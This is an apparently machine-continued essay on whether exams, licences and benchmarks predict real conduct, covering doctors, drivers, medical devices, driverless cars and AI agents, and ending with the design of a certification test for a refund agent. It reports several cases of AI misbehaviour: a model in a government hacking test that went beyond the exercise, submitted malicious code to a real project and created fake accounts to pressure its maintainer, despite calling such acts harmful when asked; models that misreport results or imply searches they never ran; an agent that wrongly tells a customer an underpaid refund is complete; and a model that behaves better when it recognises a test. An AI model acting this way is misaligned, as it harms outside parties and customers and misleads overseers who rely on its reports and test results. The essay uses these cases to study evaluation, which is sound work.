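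The doctors had also taken a written exam with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 "key feature" problems. A key feature problem presents a case and asks only about decisions where a mistake could affect the patient's outcome. Upheld complaints about quality of care were 77% more frequent when the key feature score was two standard deviations lower. The same difference in the multiple-choice score was associated with a 29% increase, which was not statistically significant. These results suggest that the key feature problems were the better predictor, but they don't prove it, because the two confidence intervals overlap a good deal.

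Range restriction was unusually mild in this study because the exam was new, and 52 doctors who never passed it could practise anyway during the transition. Complaints reflect what patients notice, though, so it isn't surprising that doctors who were rude to actors in the exam later drew complaints from patients. The effect on the 203 quality-of-care complaints is more relevant to safety, but most upheld complaints of any kind led to nothing more than a warning.

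### Road tests and hazard tests

Most adults have passed a road test, but it is hard to show that passing predicts safe driving. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, notes that people who fail are not allowed to drive alone, so nobody can compare their crashes with those of people who passed.

Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, partly got around this problem by using records from Britain, where examiners note minor faults even for drivers who pass. They matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers to questionnaires about their first six months on the road. Men who had passed with many minor faults reported no more accidents than men who had passed with few. Among women, minor faults and reported accidents were weakly linked.

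However, drivers with many test faults drove fewer miles and went out less often at night. After adjusting for this and for age, Baughan and Sexton found that drivers with more faults had more accidents. The test had apparently identified weaker drivers, who limited their driving to avoid accidents or perhaps just had less reason to drive. An AI agent that does badly on its test won't take on fewer cases unless someone limits it.

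Road test results are also inconsistent. In a study reported in the same paper, 366 learners took the test twice within a few days and heard the first result only after finishing the second test. Only 64% got the same result both times, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second. Pairs of examiners in the same car usually agreed, so most of the inconsistency came from the drivers. Many took the test when they were only good enough to pass on a good day.

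American evidence is similar. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) compared teenagers' road test results with data from a phone app that recorded how they drove, and found a limited association. One explanation in the report is that new drivers don't speed or use their phones with an examiner in the car. *Learning to Drive Safely* (2016), a review of research on learner drivers, cites a federal report that found no evidence that states with harder tests had lower crash rates, though the tests differed little between states.

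In a hazard perception test, the candidate watches video clips filmed from a driver's seat and responds as soon as a dangerous situation starts to develop. Faster responses score higher. Queensland, Australia, added one to its licensing process in 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found that drivers who failed were 25% more likely to crash in the following year (confidence interval 6% to 48%), after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove.

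The researchers could measure this because drivers who failed stayed on the road. According to SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, those drivers had to wait another year before driving at night or carrying friends. These restrictions should have reduced their crashes, so the test may be a better predictor than the 25% suggests. But the figure may also be too high, because the researchers used a statistical method to find the pass mark that best divided the drivers in their analysis, and a pass mark chosen that way tends to do worse on drivers outside the sample.

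A study in Ohio found an effect of similar size. Walshe and co-authors tested 16,914 drivers under 25 in a driving simulator when they got their licence, then checked police crash records. *Driving Skills at Licensure Can Predict Crashes Early in Licensure* (Gotkine, 2023) reports that crash risk ranged from 10% below average in the best group to 11% above.

Britain may also have had fewer crashes after it added a hazard test. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers* estimates the reduction at 11%, or nearly 10,000 accidents a year. This is better evidence that requiring the test reduces crashes than that its scores predict them, since learners who practise for it may become better at spotting hazards. None of these tests can predict how people will drive if they bought a licence without taking one, as some drivers in India have done.

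### What the better predictors have in common

The tests that predicted harm best, key feature problems and hazard clips, leave out most of the job and focus on the decisions that can go badly wrong. This focus seems to matter more than how consistently a test measures. In the Canadian data, the multiple-choice section had a reliability of 0.91, where 1 is perfect consistency, and the key feature section had only 0.64, yet the key feature score was more strongly linked with complaints.

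However, a test designer can't always tell which parts are relevant by looking at them. The National Academies recommend dropping following distance and overtaking as separate items on the American road test because examiners rarely marked errors on them and they had little predictive value, even though they sound like the dangerous parts of driving. Parallel parking, which sounds trivial, belonged to a group of items that did pick out risky drivers, perhaps because it shows whether someone can control the car. Only the section on rear-end collisions in the National Academies' hazard test predicted risky driving.

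Nearly all the evidence from medicine concerns graded scores, but a certificate usually shows only that a doctor passed, not whether they scored in the top quarter or the bottom. When Abulela and colleagues included certification in their model alongside the score, it had no statistically significant link with mortality. The model estimated about 13% lower odds of death for patients of certified doctors, so certification could well matter, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell. The first part of the US licensing exam stopped reporting numerical scores in 2022, so hospitals now have less information.

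A pass mark would sometimes lose little information. In Canada, most of the extra complaints were against doctors in the bottom quarter for communication, while the other three quarters were fairly similar. The overall clinical skills score hid this problem. It had only a borderline link with complaints because it combined the communication score with two others that didn't predict them. Tamblyn and colleagues recommend a separate pass mark for communication, which they say would take 10 to 14 cases instead of the three or four in the original exam. An AI agent that is excellent at routine renewals but poor at spotting a dangerous drug combination could likewise pass on its average.

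We know how well these tests predict performance only because someone later compared the scores with outcomes. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, a report from a British transport research company, describes four properties that made hazard perception suitable for the licensing test. Examiners could measure it objectively and reliably, experienced drivers were better at it, people could learn it, and those who were good at it had fewer collisions. Many exams could meet the first three conditions without predicting harm.

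Even a well-checked correlation applies only to the kind of people it was measured in. A doctor who scores in the top quarter has usually also spent years on the wards, and may be more diligent than one who scores in the bottom quarter. Because high scores and diligence tend to go together in people, the exam can predict the effects of diligence without measuring it. An AI model can get the same score without any of the qualities that usually come with it in a doctor, so the 8% reduction in deaths does not predict how an agent that passes the same exam will perform.

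## How well AI tests and approvals have predicted conduct in use

An AI model can pass a doctors' exam without the skills that doctors learn on the wards, such as noticing when a patient hasn't understood, so a pass is weaker evidence of how the model will perform in practice than of how a doctor will. Most of the evidence on the size of this difference comes from studies that compare a simpler test with a more realistic one. Few studies follow a system after its release and count what goes wrong, which is what a certificate for an agent is supposed to predict.

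### Medical advice to the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three large language models on ten medical cases, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to work through one or two cases as though they were the patient. Some consulted one of the models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

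When the researchers gave the models the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

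| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Part of the loss came from what participants left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

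Accuracy fell further after the models had answered, as participants listed a relevant condition only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models typically suggested about two possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were not very good at identifying the correct ones.

Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam that covered the same conditions as the participants' cases. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores on the questions for a case were largely unrelated to how participants did on that case. In several instances, a model scored above 80% while participants' success rate was below 20%.

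Simulated patients, played by a second language model, are a cheap substitute that might appeal to a certifier, but they predicted results with real people little better. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different cases. Their results were weakly related to people's on choosing the right course of action. With only ten cases per model, the researchers could also have missed a modest relationship on naming conditions.

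The study compares cases, and with three models it can't show whether a model with a higher exam score generally gives better advice. In the table, Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions from the full text but the best in conversation, which hints that a higher score might not mean better advice. However, the differences in conversation are small enough to be chance.

The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may well be better at drawing out symptoms, although Bean and colleagues doubt that higher exam scores alone would lead to better results with real users. An agent that renews prescriptions through a fixed list of questions should also lose less information than an open conversation does. The 60-point gap therefore shouldn't be assumed for every medical AI. But the 94.9% measured how often the models named conditions correctly. Patients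 are harmed by wrong decisions about what to do next, and even the models alone got those decisions right only a little over half the time.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is easier to test automatically because a computer can check whether code works. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) made from 500 real faults and requests in open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the benchmark runs automated tests on it.

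METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked whether the maintainers of those projects, who decide what goes into the code, would accept the patches that pass. Four maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

METR found that the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 21%. That comparison is too harsh on the models, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the same projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this, the gap was 24 percentage points, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were still not good enough.

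Some patches that passed the automated tests failed to fix the problem or broke something else. Others were verbose or ignored the project's style, which is a nuisance to maintainers but not a safety problem. A certifier would want to count only the first group as false passes and record the second separately.

The test scores gave some indication of how acceptable maintainers would find a model's work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model in the study, passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 and produced work that was more acceptable to maintainers. The scores were less useful for comparing models that scored similarly. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

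METR limits its conclusions because each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments, and because better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study came out in 2025. The human versions of the patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about larger jobs.

Automated tests can also reject fixes that work. OpenAI points out that the tests in these projects often check for one particular fix. METR looked for such rejections and found them in only one of 27 problems, so the scores on this benchmark were mostly too high.

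A score that is too high can make a certificate wrong even if it ranks agents correctly. A company choosing between two coding agents could still use SWE-bench Verified to avoid a much weaker one. But a certifier who has promised that at least half of an agent's patches will be acceptable needs an accurate score, and here the score was 24 points too high.

### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of how capable each model is. In November 2026 two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared them on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models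 tested met the standard on any task.

Each piece of work is graded against a list of things a good one should contain. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top two models each met 65% of the items in an earlier round. They say Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

One failure from that round would worry a certifier more than the average does. While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A marking scheme can credit the rest of such a report even though the main conclusion is wrong. The Canadian clinical exam had the same weakness because it averaged communication scores, which predicted complaints, with scores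 for skills that didn't.

A single index can hide differences between tasks, even on benchmarks rather than real work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164, so the overall index was a poor guide for anyone buying a coding agent.

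The 17-point gap is probably less reliable than it looks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the earlier round had only 11 tasks, so a few tasks can change the average a lot. The standard is also that of one small employer with its own preferences about charts. The same comparison at a hospital or a bank would be useful. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a broader test of this kind, the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's.

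Epoch's researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The task was to make the same charts that staff make, to the same standard, so passing it was a good reason to hand over some of the work. Epoch hasn't said how often the charts have gone wrong since.

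Certifiers should check an existing benchmark before using it. Mantell and Stewart report that in Epoch's latest batch of reviews, one benchmark was sound, three were flawed, and four provided too little information to judge.

### What a model answers and what it does

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across evidence that asking an agent whether it will respect limits, though easy, can be a poor way to predict whether it will.

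AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

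AISI's researchers then rebuilt the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. In its reasoning during the task, it often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

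A certifier who had relied on an interview would have passed the model, because it gave the right answers. People also break rules they know, such as speed limits, but an examiner can at least assume that a person who calls an act harmful will feel some reluctance to do it. In this model, calling an act harmful was only loosely connected to reluctance to do it.

The nine runs out of 43 don't measure how often Mythos 5 misbehaves for customers, because AISI had asked it to hack, with an open internet connection and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. A prescription agent without access to a web browser couldn't have done most of this.

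However, the rebuilt simulation reproduced the behaviour, which counts in favour of testing what an agent does. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had built the simulation before the incident, when they didn't yet know what to look for. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation might be simulated. Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

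### Medical devices and driverless cars

Official approvals have one advantage over benchmarks as evidence, because the products went into use and somebody kept records of what happened.

Manufacturers bring most AI medical devices to market in the United States by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which doesn't usually require a trial on patients. Branden Lee and colleagues, in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, checked the recall records of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. The recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published evidence of a test on patients or their data.

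This fits the idea that testing a product under realistic conditions catches faults that paperwork misses, and the early recalls suggest that many of the faults could have been found beforehand. The evidence is still fairly weak, because companies that validate their products may also be more careful in other ways or make different kinds of device. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault, so a device that hardly anyone uses can have a perfect record. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because hospitals use their products more and so find more faults. No recall was recorded for 94% of authorised devices, but that doesn't show that authorisation screened out bad ones, because nobody knows the base rate.

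Most of these devices do one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan for a doctor to review. Driverless cars act on their own, which makes them closer to AI agents. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Both already held permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

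On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

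Waymo kept its permits and expanded. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. Because serious crashes are rare, the true reduction in them could differ considerably from 85%.

Judged only by their permits, the two companies looked equally safe in September 2023. The permits gave little information about which company was safer because the state relied heavily on each manufacturer's own statement that it had tested its cars and found them safe. The state had no equivalent of the road test that new drivers take.

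A stricter test might not have separated them either. One terrible crash doesn't show that Cruise's cars had a higher crash rate overall, and the mistake happened with a person under the car after a collision that someone else had caused, a situation few examiners would have thought to include. The suspension was also partly due to what Cruise told the regulator afterwards, which no test of the car could have predicted.

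### Tests drawn from real use

The most favourable evidence comes from developers who test a new model on real user requests. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers described one such method, which they call production evaluations. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove details that could identify the user, and replace the last reply with a new one from the unreleased model. They then use an automated grader to estimate how often the new replies contain a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user. After release, they can compare this estimate with the rate of the same misbehaviour in live conversations.

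This is a proper test of predictive validity because the forecast precedes the outcome. The estimates were a reasonable guide to the rates after release. The method also revealed problems that nobody had written a test for, such as GPT-5.1 sometimes using its web browsing tool as a calculator while giving users the impression that it had searched for something.

There is good reason to expect this method to work better than an exam. The requests include the vague and half-finished messages that the models failed to handle in Bean and colleagues' study, in roughly the proportions people send them. They also look like ordinary use, so a model is less likely to behave differently because it is being tested.

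Testing a new model on old conversations is harder when the model is an agent. A chatbot's reply can be discarded after grading, but an agent that sends an email or cancels an order changes what happens next, so someone has to simulate the inbox or the shop. Old conversations also record how people talked to the previous model, and people may ask a more capable one for riskier things. Because the same kind of grader counts misbehaviour before and after release, both figures omit any deception it can't detect, so they could agree closely and both be too low.

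OpenAI was also checking its own product with its own records. An outside certifier would need logs from the developer, or from a hospital or shop where the agent will work, and a new service has no logs. Where records exist, they are the best starting point found so far for forecasting how often an agent will misbehave.

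## Choosing the task and building the test from it

A certifier can draw test cases from records of real use only after deciding what the agent is for. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds of up to $100 without a person checking each one. The certifier has to define the job, list what could go wrong, collect cases and decide how to score them.

### Writing the scope

"Handles refunds" is too vague to test. A usable scope might look like this:

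- Task: decide refund requests for goods bought in the last 60 days, and pay those the shop's policy allows.
- Users: customers writing in English through the shop's own chat.
- Tools: order search, the refund policy, the payment system's refund function, and a form that opens a case for a member of staff.
- Data: the customer's own orders and messages, but no other customer's records.
- Permissions: up to $100 per order and $200 per customer per month, paid only to the original payment method. The agent can't issue credits or change an address.
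- Cases for a person: anything over the limits, suspected fraud, injuries, and any customer who asks for a human.

The monthly limit is needed because a cap on each refund doesn't cap the total. The test also depends on how the limits are enforced. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100, the certifier only has to confirm that the block works. But if the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the certifier has to test whether the agent keeps to it when a customer presses for more.

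*Delegation Rights*, which argued that permission to compare products shouldn't extend to buying them, would also set a stricter standard for taking action than for handling information. The standard would be stricter still for actions that are irreversible, costly, legally significant or harmful to third parties if they go wrong. An agent that explains the refund policy correctly would therefore still need a separate test before it could make payments.

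The paper's table of what certification should examine covers privacy, load on the platform's systems, authorisation, logs, security and liability. It is a good checklist for writing a scope but provides no evidence that an agent that satisfies it will be safe. An agent could meet all six requirements and still pay the wrong amounts. The paper presents an economic model in which a certified agent's expected risk falls below a threshold, but it doesn't explain how to measure that risk. In its simulation of AI-assisted shopping, which uses assumed numbers, certification yielded $3.73 billion by encouraging investment and only $0.05 billion by reducing risk directly.

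If a rule tells an agent to hand a case to a person, the agent needs a working way to reach that person. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a refund case in which the agent had to refer flagged customers to a supervisor without revealing the flag. The policy didn't give the supervisor's address, so the agent asked the customer for it.

### An outcome measure for each harm

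A refund agent can do several kinds of harm, and no single measure catches them all.

| Harm | Outcome measure |
|---|---|
| Pays too much, or pays the wrong person | Dollars wrongly paid per 1,000 requests, from an audit of orders and returned goods |
| Refuses or underpays a valid claim | Share of refusals that a second review overturns, including those nobody appealed |
| Reveals private data or internal notes | Disclosures per 1,000 conversations |
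| Promises something the shop won't do | Promises per 1,000 conversations that the shop's records contradict |
| Leaves a customer stranded | Share of handovers that no member of staff picks up within a day |

The choice of measure can decide whether an agent passes. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an August 2024 experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled their routine chats. Customers rated those chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share who came back about the same issue within a week rose by only 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although a finer analysis by the hour found a similar rise that was statistically significant. A certifier might therefore have failed this agent on ratings but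 passed it on repeat contacts.

Neither measure would catch overpayments, since a customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain. They can miss underpayments too. In one chat that Wang and colleagues reproduce, a customer had paid 653 and got back 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A human worker then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest. If the customer had given up after the agent's reply, the repeat-contact measure would have counted the case as resolved.

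### Agreement with a human expert

The easiest way to judge the agent's decisions is to compare them with an experienced employee's, but this is only a rough measure of accuracy. The shop has thousands of past decisions to compare with and doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But suppose the employee gets 90% of yes-or-no refund decisions right, and the agent agrees with the employee 95% of the time. The agent is right 95% of the time if every disagreement corrects a mistake by the employee, but only 85% of the time if every disagreement is a new mistake.

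A benchmark can also reward copying human mistakes. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested language models against recorded human decisions, including whether a lender had approved a loan. A model was "correct" if it predicted the approval, whether or not the borrower repaid. This scoring was reasonable for studying when models defer to people, but it would be a poor way to certify a lending agent.

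The employee and the agent may also be missing the same information. If both see only a convincing fake photo of a broken kettle, both will probably approve the refund, and so they will agree. Such fraud is a realistic worry, and *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) investigates it with merchants and platform workers. Several of the workers were outsourced staff who carried out set rules or passed cases on. Agreement with them would mostly show that the agent follows the same rules.

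A better check is evidence that arrives later, such as what was in the returned parcel, the courier's record, or a dispute with the customer's bank. But shops often let customers keep cheap broken goods, and then never learn whether the claim was true. The certifier should also record whether the agent had enough information to decide correctly. Approving a fake claim that nobody could have spotted isn't poor judgment, but the shop still loses the money.

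Written answer keys need the same scrutiny. τ-bench is a widely used benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and follows a company policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of its 50 airline tasks. Nine answer keys contradicted the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers found the faults partly by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which better agents did worse, and a certifier could easily do the same. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) also had to correct 101 of its 580 customer-service tasks before using them.

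### Drawing the test cases

The certifier needs a random sample of the shop's real requests to estimate how often the agent goes wrong on an ordinary day. But a random sample will contain few of the cases that cause the most harm, so the certifier has to add some. Hard cases for the refund agent might include a claim for $100.50, an order paid partly by gift card, or two customers with the same name. The certifier should keep scores on these cases separate from scores on the random sample, because combining them would make the average depend on how many hard cases the certifier wrote.

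The test should also include hostile inputs. Some simulated customers in *τ*-bench have instructions to keep pressing for an exception to the policy, and Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but on these tasks GPT-4 Turbo granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade about four times as often. A buyer comparing only overall scores would have missed this difference. The ratio is rough because 13 tasks is a small sample, and both models are old.

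In some cases, the right answer should be not to give a refund. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has several such cases that a certifier could adapt. In one, a customer demands far more than the agent may give, and the policy requires a finance department approval that doesn't exist. The agent fails if it promises the money or claims to have passed the request on. In another, a comment on the customer's ticket falsely says that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund.

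In a third case, the shop instructs the agent never to say that it has denied a refund, but to say that the finance department is reviewing the request. An agent that obeys misleads the customer. The certifier has to decide in advance whether obedience or honesty counts as a pass, and should state the choice in the scope.

### Why coverage belongs beside accuracy

An agent can pass a task without doing any work when the right answer is to do nothing. *τ*-bench mostly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent passes some tasks just by leaving the database alone. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that doing nothing still passed five of the 115 retail tasks.

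An agent that hands every case to a person exploits the same loophole and gets a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful actions. The invented figures below compare three agents on 1,000 requests, 200 of which need a person.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled alone (coverage) | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| Wrong actions | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Requests with no wrong action | 98.4% | 99.7% | 100% |
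| Accuracy on requests handled alone | 98% | 99% | none to measure |
| Necessary handovers made | 190 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Unnecessary handovers | 10 | 500 | 800 |

Agent C is the "safest" but useless. Agent B is slightly more accurate than Agent A, but perhaps only because it kept the easy requests. A certificate should therefore report coverage, accuracy on the requests the agent handled alone, and the rates of unnecessary and missed handovers. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports both handover measures for a customer-triage agent. More than 90% of its handovers were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have made.

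How cautious the agent should be depends on the cost of a wrong decision, *w*, and the cost of handing over, *h*. If the agent's decision has a probability *p* of being right, acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average, so the agent should hand over when *p* is below 1 − *h*/*w*. If a wrong refund costs the shop $60 and a staff review costs $6, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

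Models don't follow this rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether to act on it or hand over. GPT-5-mini was evenly split between acting and handing over at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Across the eight models, size didn't predict caution. Instructions did make a difference. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini more time to reason and told it that an error was four times as bad as a handover, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. The certifier therefore has to test the agent with the instructions it will be given in deployment.

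The rule also assumes that a handover takes only staff time and fixes the problem. In the Taobao experiment, this was roughly true when a request exceeded the agent's abilities. Those chats took longer than similar chats handled entirely by people, but ratings and repeat contacts were about the same. When an algorithm triggered the handover because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower and repeat contacts six percentage points higher. These handovers came later in the chat, and the workers put less effort into them. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, because Wang and colleagues could match chats only on features such as the customer's first message, and the comparison group included customers who never became angry. Even so, a test should follow each chat to its end instead of counting the handover itself as a success.

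### Scoring conduct as well as results

An agent can reach the right result in a way that will cause harm later. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking number. The caller was genuine this time, but a thief who guessed a number could get a booking changed in the same way.

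The researchers divide reliability into four dimensions and use twelve measures to assess them. They tested 15 models on 26 *τ*-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys and on GAIA, a set of 165 open-ended tasks for a general assistant.

Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing each time. The researchers ran every task five times and scored the results as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that approves a valid refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04, while one that approves it every time or refuses it every time scores 1. An agent that is always wrong can therefore get a perfect score, though the certifier can exclude such a case from the scope. Every model's results varied between runs, even though the researchers set randomness to zero wherever they could.

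Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or data was reformatted. Their robustness varied much more when the researchers reworded the request, which is worrying for a refund agent because customers word their requests differently.

Predictability is whether the agent's confidence can be used to predict when it will fail, which the handover rule above depends on. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They had also generally become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA.

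The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious its breaches are on average. An agent with minor breaches (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one with the most serious breaches (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly leave safety out of their overall average and treat it as a separate limit, but a certificate should also report serious breaches separately. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach in their tests, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

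Many of the refund agent's rules are simple enough for a program to check in the logs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight such rules, including verifying the customer before acting on an order, confirming eligibility before moving money, and refunding exactly the authorised amount. Judging whether a reply was considerate is harder to automate. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated graders agreed with people 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy.

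Rabanser and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks, and they relied on a language model to identify breaches. They argue that their measures could have given warning of well-known failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to these failures after they had happened. Nobody has yet shown that agents with better scores on these measures do less harm in use.

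### How narrow the scope should be

A narrow certificate should predict safe performance better, because the test can include a larger share of the situations the agent will meet. Consistent with this, Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years of new models, reliability improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so structure may not fully explain the gap.

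Narrow scopes require many certificates. A shop that sells three kinds of goods in four countries and pays refunds in two ways would need 24 certificates to cover each combination separately. Few buyers would read them all, and the cost would favour large developers. It would be better to split the scope only where the harms, tools or rules change. Sales of socks and kettles can probably share a certificate. Refunds to a card and refunds by gift card perhaps need separate ones, because a thief can spend a gift card before anyone notices.

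A narrow scope also makes use outside it more likely. A shop that is happy with its refund agent will want it to handle exchanges, then warranty claims. Customers also make requests outside the scope. Alibaba gave its agent only chats it had already sorted as routine, yet 44% of the agent's chats in the matched sample went to a person because the request turned out to be beyond the agent. One reason was that customers changed their request partway through. The scope therefore has to be enforceable during the conversation, through blocked permissions and handover rules, as Utah attempts with its list of medicines. The test should include customers who start with a refund and move on to something else.

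The certificate should also state what share of the shop's requests it covers. At Alibaba, only 5.8% of chats were routine enough for the agent, so even a perfect certificate would have applied only to those.

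## How many trials to run and where to set the pass mark

After choosing the test cases, the certifier has to decide how many to run and how many errors to allow. A few hundred cases will usually expose an agent that often makes mistakes, but tens of thousands may be too few to rule out a rare error that could kill someone.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent fails each case with probability *p*, independently of the other cases. Its chance of passing all *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

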